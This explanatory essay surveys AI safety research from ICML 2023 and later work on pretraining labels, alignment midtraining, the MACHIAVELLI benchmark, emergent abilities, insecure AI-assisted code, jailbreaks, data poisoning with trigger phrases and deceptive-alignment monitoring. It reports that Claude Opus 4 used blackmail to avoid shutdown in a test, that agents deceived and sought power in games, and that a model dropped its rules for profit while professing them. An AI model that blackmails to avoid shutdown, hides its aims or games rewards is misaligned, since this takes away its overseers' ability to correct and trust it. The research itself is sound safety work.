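Google soon tried the labels in PaLM 2. Korbak and colleagues mention that the model's developers got good results on toxicity by labeling only a fraction of the pretraining data.

The 2023 claim has held in part at larger scale. Labels and selected text in pretraining change the behavior of models with billions of parameters, but the case for using them from the start of pretraining has weakened, and the effects were fragile in the largest experiments.

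The closest thing to a repeat of the original comparison comes from Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, who trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scattered a warning label through harmful passages, and when the model wrote, a search procedure discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that label. They also had a language model rewrite harmful web pages as explanations of the harm, and added refusals and moral lessons. All models then went through the same kind of safety fine-tuning, after which they almost never complied with harmful requests. The differences appeared only after a further, innocent round of fine-tuning on school mathematics:

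| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning labels | 8.4% |

When the warning labels appeared only in fine-tuning, the figure was about 30 percent. This supports Korbak's claim and suggests that the advantage of using the labels in pretraining is that their effect survives later training better. But as in 2023, the model with early labels was also trained on many more of them.

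Conditional training works on much bigger models, at least for improving ability. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) labelled documents by quality on a five-step scale and trained models with 7.5 to 12 billion parameters on them. Labelling only the mathematics and code in the training data raised a 7.5-billion-parameter model's average score on standard tests from 43.1 to 48.7. They didn't test whether the models behaved better.

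Filtering training data has had mixed results. In Maini's experiment, a model trained only on the safest text was worse at handling harmful requests, perhaps because its training data contained nothing like them. Filtering seems better suited to keeping knowledge of particular technical subjects out of a model, and developers still use it for simpler purposes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data before pretraining and teaching principles at a later stage.

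### Text about AI

Newer work studies what models learn from text about AI. The concern is that a model trained on many accounts of AI turning against people will come to expect such behaviour of an AI assistant, and then produce it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, with Korbak as lead author, also addresses this concern.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested how text about AI in the pretraining data affects the choices of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of invented situations, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to the model's own goals. After ordinary pretraining, the model chose the bad action 45 percent of the time. Filtering out most text about AI lowered this to 31 percent. Adding stories of badly behaved AI raised it to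 51 percent, and adding stories of well-behaved AI, about 1 percent of the data, lowered it to 9 percent. The researchers wrote the stories around these questions, but the stories of well-behaved AI also cut the rate from 40 to 6 percent on a separate set of questions for which they had written none.

The advantage survived fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, fine-tuned models chose badly 9 percent of the time if they had been trained on the good stories and 34 percent if they had not. But the stories didn't have to come early. Without that instruction, a model trained on them throughout pretraining chose badly 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for a model trained on about a tenth as many at the very end. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that measures such as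 rewriting harmful text often work best if they begin 20 to 60 percent of the way through pretraining, although starting early helps when a program steers the model's output for safety.

Choosing between two written options is very different from acting, but the 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak for a harder test. Anthropic has applied the idea to stronger models. Claude Opus 4 had used blackmail in a fictional test to avoid being shut down, and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) describes how the company came to attribute this mainly to internet text about evil AI. In a related Anthropic experiment, models trained on documents about their intended principles before fine-tuning misbehaved less in such tests than models that were only fine-tuned, whether the fine-tuning used 1,250 examples or 80,000.

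This kind of training, on documents between pretraining and fine-tuning, is called midtraining. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) casts the most doubt on it, with results from models of up to 110 billion parameters. The models chose ships for trading voyages in a fictional world. One was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, then fine-tuned on 8,192 cases in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning cases (2 percent) with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13 percent. The two versions endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, so questioning the model would not have exposed the change. Baines and colleagues caution that the leading companies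 may use better methods than the published ones.

Korbak also co-authored a later paper that builds directly on the 2023 labels. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a new token and trained a model on documents stating that AI systems misbehave only where this token appears. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice with the token present and tested it with the token absent. In a model with 120 billion parameters, the method reduced the rate of dangerous advice from 49 to 21 percent and other misbehaviour from 41 to 17 percent. It did not work reliably at 30 or 550 billion parameters, and telling the model that it was in a sandbox could bring the bad behaviour back. Simply instructing the model during fine-tuning to give harmful advice worked at least as well, without any special midtraining.

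## Testing models for harmful behaviour, and two workshops

Korbak and colleagues scored their models on short, separate texts. In *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?*, also in the main sessions in Honolulu, Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark (a standard set of tests) that scores an AI agent on a long series of decisions. The agent plays text adventures. It reads a scene of a few paragraphs, picks one of the listed actions and moves to the next scene. The benchmark has 134 games with 572,322 scenes in total, and a playthrough takes around a hundred steps.

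### Points and conduct in text games

Each game awards points for reaching goals, and the benchmark adds labels for what the player does along the way. Thirteen labels mark ethical violations, including deception, stealing, spying and killing. Another, disutility, marks actions that leave other characters worse off. Four more track the player's power: physical energy, money, influence over other people's well-being, and social influence. A program adds up the labels over a playthrough and compares the total with the average for a player who picks actions at random. A score of 100 means the total equals that average.

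Pan and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. The first uses reinforcement learning. It practises a game many times and learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each scene $s$, which is roughly the points it can expect after taking that action. The second is a language model, GPT-4 in the original tests, which reads the scene, the actions and a list of goals without practising the game first.

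Both kinds also had a version meant to behave better. The language model got an extra instruction to act ethically. The reinforcement learning agent got an "artificial conscience", a second model $h$ that estimates how harmful an action is. If the estimate exceeds a threshold $\gamma$, the program subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the action's value:

$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[h(s,a)>\gamma].$$

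Suppose (with invented numbers) that robbing a merchant is worth 5 points, bargaining is worth 4, and the penalty for robbery is 2. The robbery's value drops to 3, so the agent bargains. If the robbery were worth 20 points, the agent would still commit it.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, reran the comparison on ten of the benchmark's thirty test games. They replaced GPT-4 with LLaMA 2 7B, a small open model.

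| Agent | Share of available points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning | 29.7% | 162 | 164 |
| The same, with artificial conscience | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
| Language model | 12.8% | 104 | 101 |
| The same, told to act ethically | 12.4% | 97 | 99 |

The agent trained only for points committed 62 percent more violations than the random player. The artificial conscience removed about nine-tenths of this excess and reduced the agent's score by only 7 percent. These games involve a trade-off between score and conduct, but most of the wrongdoing wasn't necessary for winning.

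The language model's figures are hard to interpret because it earned barely more points than random play, and an agent that can't pursue a goal effectively has little opportunity to cheat for it. The ethical instruction reduced killing slightly and left deception unchanged.

Mujtaba and colleagues also tried to improve an agent's conduct without retraining it. While the agent plays, their program mixes its action probabilities with those of classifiers that recognise a given violation:

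$$\pi(a)=(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a)+\alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a).$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, violations fell to 100 but points fell by almost half, to 15.6 percent. Mujtaba and colleagues consider this better than the artificial conscience. Judging by their own figures, the conscience seems to offer the better trade-off, though the comparison isn't exact, since each steered agent avoided only one type of violation. Agents that avoided killing also tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offer these as milder alternatives. Used in reverse, the method pushed agents that had been trained with a conscience back towards the unrestrained agent's levels of deception and killing.

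In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) use the artificial conscience and the ethical instruction to argue that technology isn't always morally neutral, since a designer can build a ranking of good and bad actions into an agent. The games support that modest claim.

MACHIAVELLI can compare two agents on the same games and show whether a safety measure changes their choices, but its scores are much weaker evidence about a deployed model. They can't show how often a commercial assistant would deceive its users. Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, who used MACHIAVELLI to study how to supervise agents, point out in *BELLS* (2024) that it doesn't try to represent a realistic setting in which an AI system could do harm. Some of the games offer few harmless actions, so a high harm score may reflect the plot. In Mujtaba's tests, even an agent that could read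 the labels and tried to avoid killing still killed 30 percent as often as the random player. The scores are also totals, so an agent that stays in a game longer has more chances to do wrong.

Two other papers in the main sessions dealt with failures that ordinary testing may miss. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, by Jones and colleagues, showed that an automatic search can find harmless-looking prompts that make a model produce abuse about celebrities. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, by Wan, Wallace and colleagues, found that as few as 100 planted training examples can make a model misbehave whenever a chosen phrase appears, and that larger models are more vulnerable.

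### The workshop on deployable generative AI

On Friday 28 July a full-day workshop, Challenges in Deployable Generative AI, was about the difficulties of deploying models that produce text, images or other data. Its organisers hoped that experience with large language models would help in fields such as medicine and biology, where mistakes have serious consequences. They asked for work on models that combine several kinds of data, on properties such as safety, fairness and privacy, and on evaluation involving people.

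ICML's *Challenges of Deploying Generative AI* (2023) lists eight invited speakers. Deep Ganguli worked at Anthropic, Pamela Mishkin at OpenAI and Tim Salimans at Google. The other five worked at Princeton, Toronto, Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and New York University, and one of them also worked at the biotechnology company Genentech.

The 64 posters at ICML's *Challenges in Deployable Generative AI* workshop covered much more than language model safety. Judging by their titles, about 21 concerned images or video, 6 privacy and 4 medicine or biology. About 26 concerned language models, but only three or so of these were about safety in the narrow sense of finding or removing dangerous behaviour. At least as many posters were about stopping image generators from producing offensive pictures. Other language model posters dealt with recommendations, disaster planning or writing Rust code. The posters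 also included the single-list watermark of Zhao and colleagues.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The best-known poster was about measurement. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had defined an ability as "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

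Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has $k$ tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$. If its errors are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is

$$P(\text{exact match})=p^k,$$

while the expected number of wrong tokens is $k(1-p)$. For an answer of ten tokens:

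| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

When a model's per-token accuracy rises from 50 to 80 percent, its exact-match score rises only to 11 percent. When per-token accuracy then reaches 95 percent, the exact-match score jumps to 60 percent. The ability therefore seems to appear suddenly on a graph of exact-match scores, although the number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout.

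Small tests make the effect stronger. A model whose true exact-match rate is 0.1 percent has about a 91 percent chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. It then looks as if it can't do the task at all.

Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in another way. If a model's probability for the correct one of two answers rises from 45 to 55 percent, its grade on that question goes from 0 to 1. Its Brier score, which for two options can be defined as the squared difference between 1 and the correct answer's probability, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20.

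Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores jumped with model size. When the researchers instead counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. More test questions showed that even the smaller models did better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. In a list of emergent abilities that another researcher had compiled by hand, more than 92 percent of the cases were scored by exact match or multiple-choice grading. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump in multiple-choice grades, the jump disappeared when they used the Brier score instead. They also created apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported them, by choosing a strict enough score.

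Researchers responding in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) accepted much of this but not the whole conclusion. Wei answered that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University objected that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which scores will jump, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said that some jumps persist even with continuous scores or answers that take a single step. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also reports that continuous scores smooth out some jumps and leave others.

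Wei's reply matters for safety because a harmful task with ten steps may fail unless every step succeeds, so the danger could rise as abruptly as an exact-match score. Researchers who measure the separate steps might still see it coming. The paper therefore gives a good reason to track partial success, but much less reason to expect dangerous abilities to arrive slowly. It won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, in December 2023.

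### Insecure code and misplaced confidence

Another poster tested people who use a model. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 programmers, most of them students, up to two hours for a set of security-related tasks. At random, 33 of them got an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, and 14 did not. Everyone could search the web. The researchers dropped one of the six tasks because its wording had been too vague. On the remaining five, these shares of participants wrote fully secure solutions:

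| Task | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message cryptographically | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from a permitted folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in the language C | 21% | 14% |

The assistant often produced code that worked but was unsafe. In the signing task, for example, it tended to use libraries whose documentation warned that they were insecure. One participant added the missing library, checked that the program ran, and handed it in.

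On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those with the assistant, the ones who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more. In the file task, their trust averaged 4.0 on the survey scale, compared with 1.5 for those who wrote secure code.

The abstract calls the assisted code "significantly less secure", which is stronger than the statistics support. The groups were small, so the 3 and 21 percent in the signing task are one person out of 33 and three out of 14. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant as without it, but the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, the adjusted analysis showed no significant effect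 of the assistant on any single task.

Other results from the period suggest a smaller effect. According to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), Sandoval and colleagues found only 10 percent more security bugs among people who wrote C with an assistant, and a 2023 replication found insecure code in 27 percent of an assistant's suggestions, compared with 37 percent in the original study. Codex was far weaker than the coding models of 2026, so Perry's percentages are now mostly of historical interest. Users' overconfidence may last longer, because it depends on whether people check code that seems to work.

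### From fooling image classifiers to breaking safety training

The second edition of the workshop New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning took place on the same Friday. Adversarial machine learning studies inputs designed to make a model fail. For years its standard example was a picture with changes too small for people to notice that made an image classifier mistake one object for another. The first edition's programme, in AdvML Frontiers' *New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), reflects this history, with talks on object recognition in primates and on physical attacks against visual classifiers.

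The organisers widened the themes for 2023 because of ChatGPT and image generators such as Stable Diffusion, as they explain in ICML's *Workshops* (2023). Most papers were still about the robustness of classifiers, but ICML's programme also includes work on jailbreaks through images, hidden triggers in language models and the use of chatbots for fraud. One poster was about preventing reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its designers want. Reward hacking is the problem behind the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

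Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon gave the last keynote, on attacks against models with safety training. The paper it was based on had appeared the day before. Metz (2023), in the New York Times, reported that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and the Center for AI Safety had found ways around the safety measures of all the leading chatbots. According to the abstract of Kolter's *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, the researchers were most surprised that attacks developed on openly available models also worked on commercial ones such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Keeping a model's parameters secret was therefore not enough to protect it.

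The result showed that a model can refuse harmful requests in ordinary use and still comply when someone deliberately searches for an input that works. Korbak and colleagues had seen something similar on a small scale, when their pretraining labels slowed automated attacks but didn't stop them. Work on image classifiers also gave reason to expect this, since researchers had spent years trying to make them robust and were still presenting new attacks and defences in Honolulu.

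One response is to add safeguards, separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. Dorn and colleagues describe several in use by 2024, some of which look for jailbreaks. They don't consider such programs sufficient on their own, and the existing ones could not easily supervise agents. For instance, if an agent made a promise in the third step of a game and broke it in the thirtieth, a program that reads one step at a time would miss this.

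Dorn and colleagues collected 200 MACHIAVELLI playthroughs by language model agents. In half of them, the agents had instructions to behave as unethically as possible. After 80 steps, a simple detector could tell the two groups apart with a score of 0.97 out of 1. The unethical agents were easy to detect because they had no instructions to hide what they were doing.

### Models that hide their aims

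Presented as a five-minute talk at the adversarial workshop, *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring* (Carranza, Pai and colleagues, 2023) treats the model itself as a possible adversary. "Deceptive alignment" is the field's term for a model that seems to behave reasonably while secretly changing its behaviour for reasons of its own. The co-authors included Schaeffer and Koyejo, who had argued that sudden abilities may be a mirage.

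Their two-page paper has no experiments. It identifies places where a deceptive model could act unnoticed. Models had begun to write and select training data for other models, and nobody had a good way to check whether this data served a hidden purpose. Models also helped train other models, as a reward model does in RLHF. And a model might give a normal answer to a normal question for abnormal reasons, which testing only its answers can't reveal. Carranza and colleagues concluded that fixed benchmarks such as MACHIAVELLI were not enough, and that researchers should monitor models throughout training and look for unusual patterns in their internal workings.

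Researchers have since tried this in controlled settings. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. One team found the objective by inspecting the model's internals and using prompts designed to reveal it. In another experiment, Ji and colleagues greatly reduced a model's deceptive behaviour by monitoring both its actions and its internal state as it reasoned.

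Asking a model about its aims is a poor substitute for testing its behaviour. In Baines and colleagues' trading-ship experiment, conversation didn't reveal which version of the model would abandon its rules for profit.
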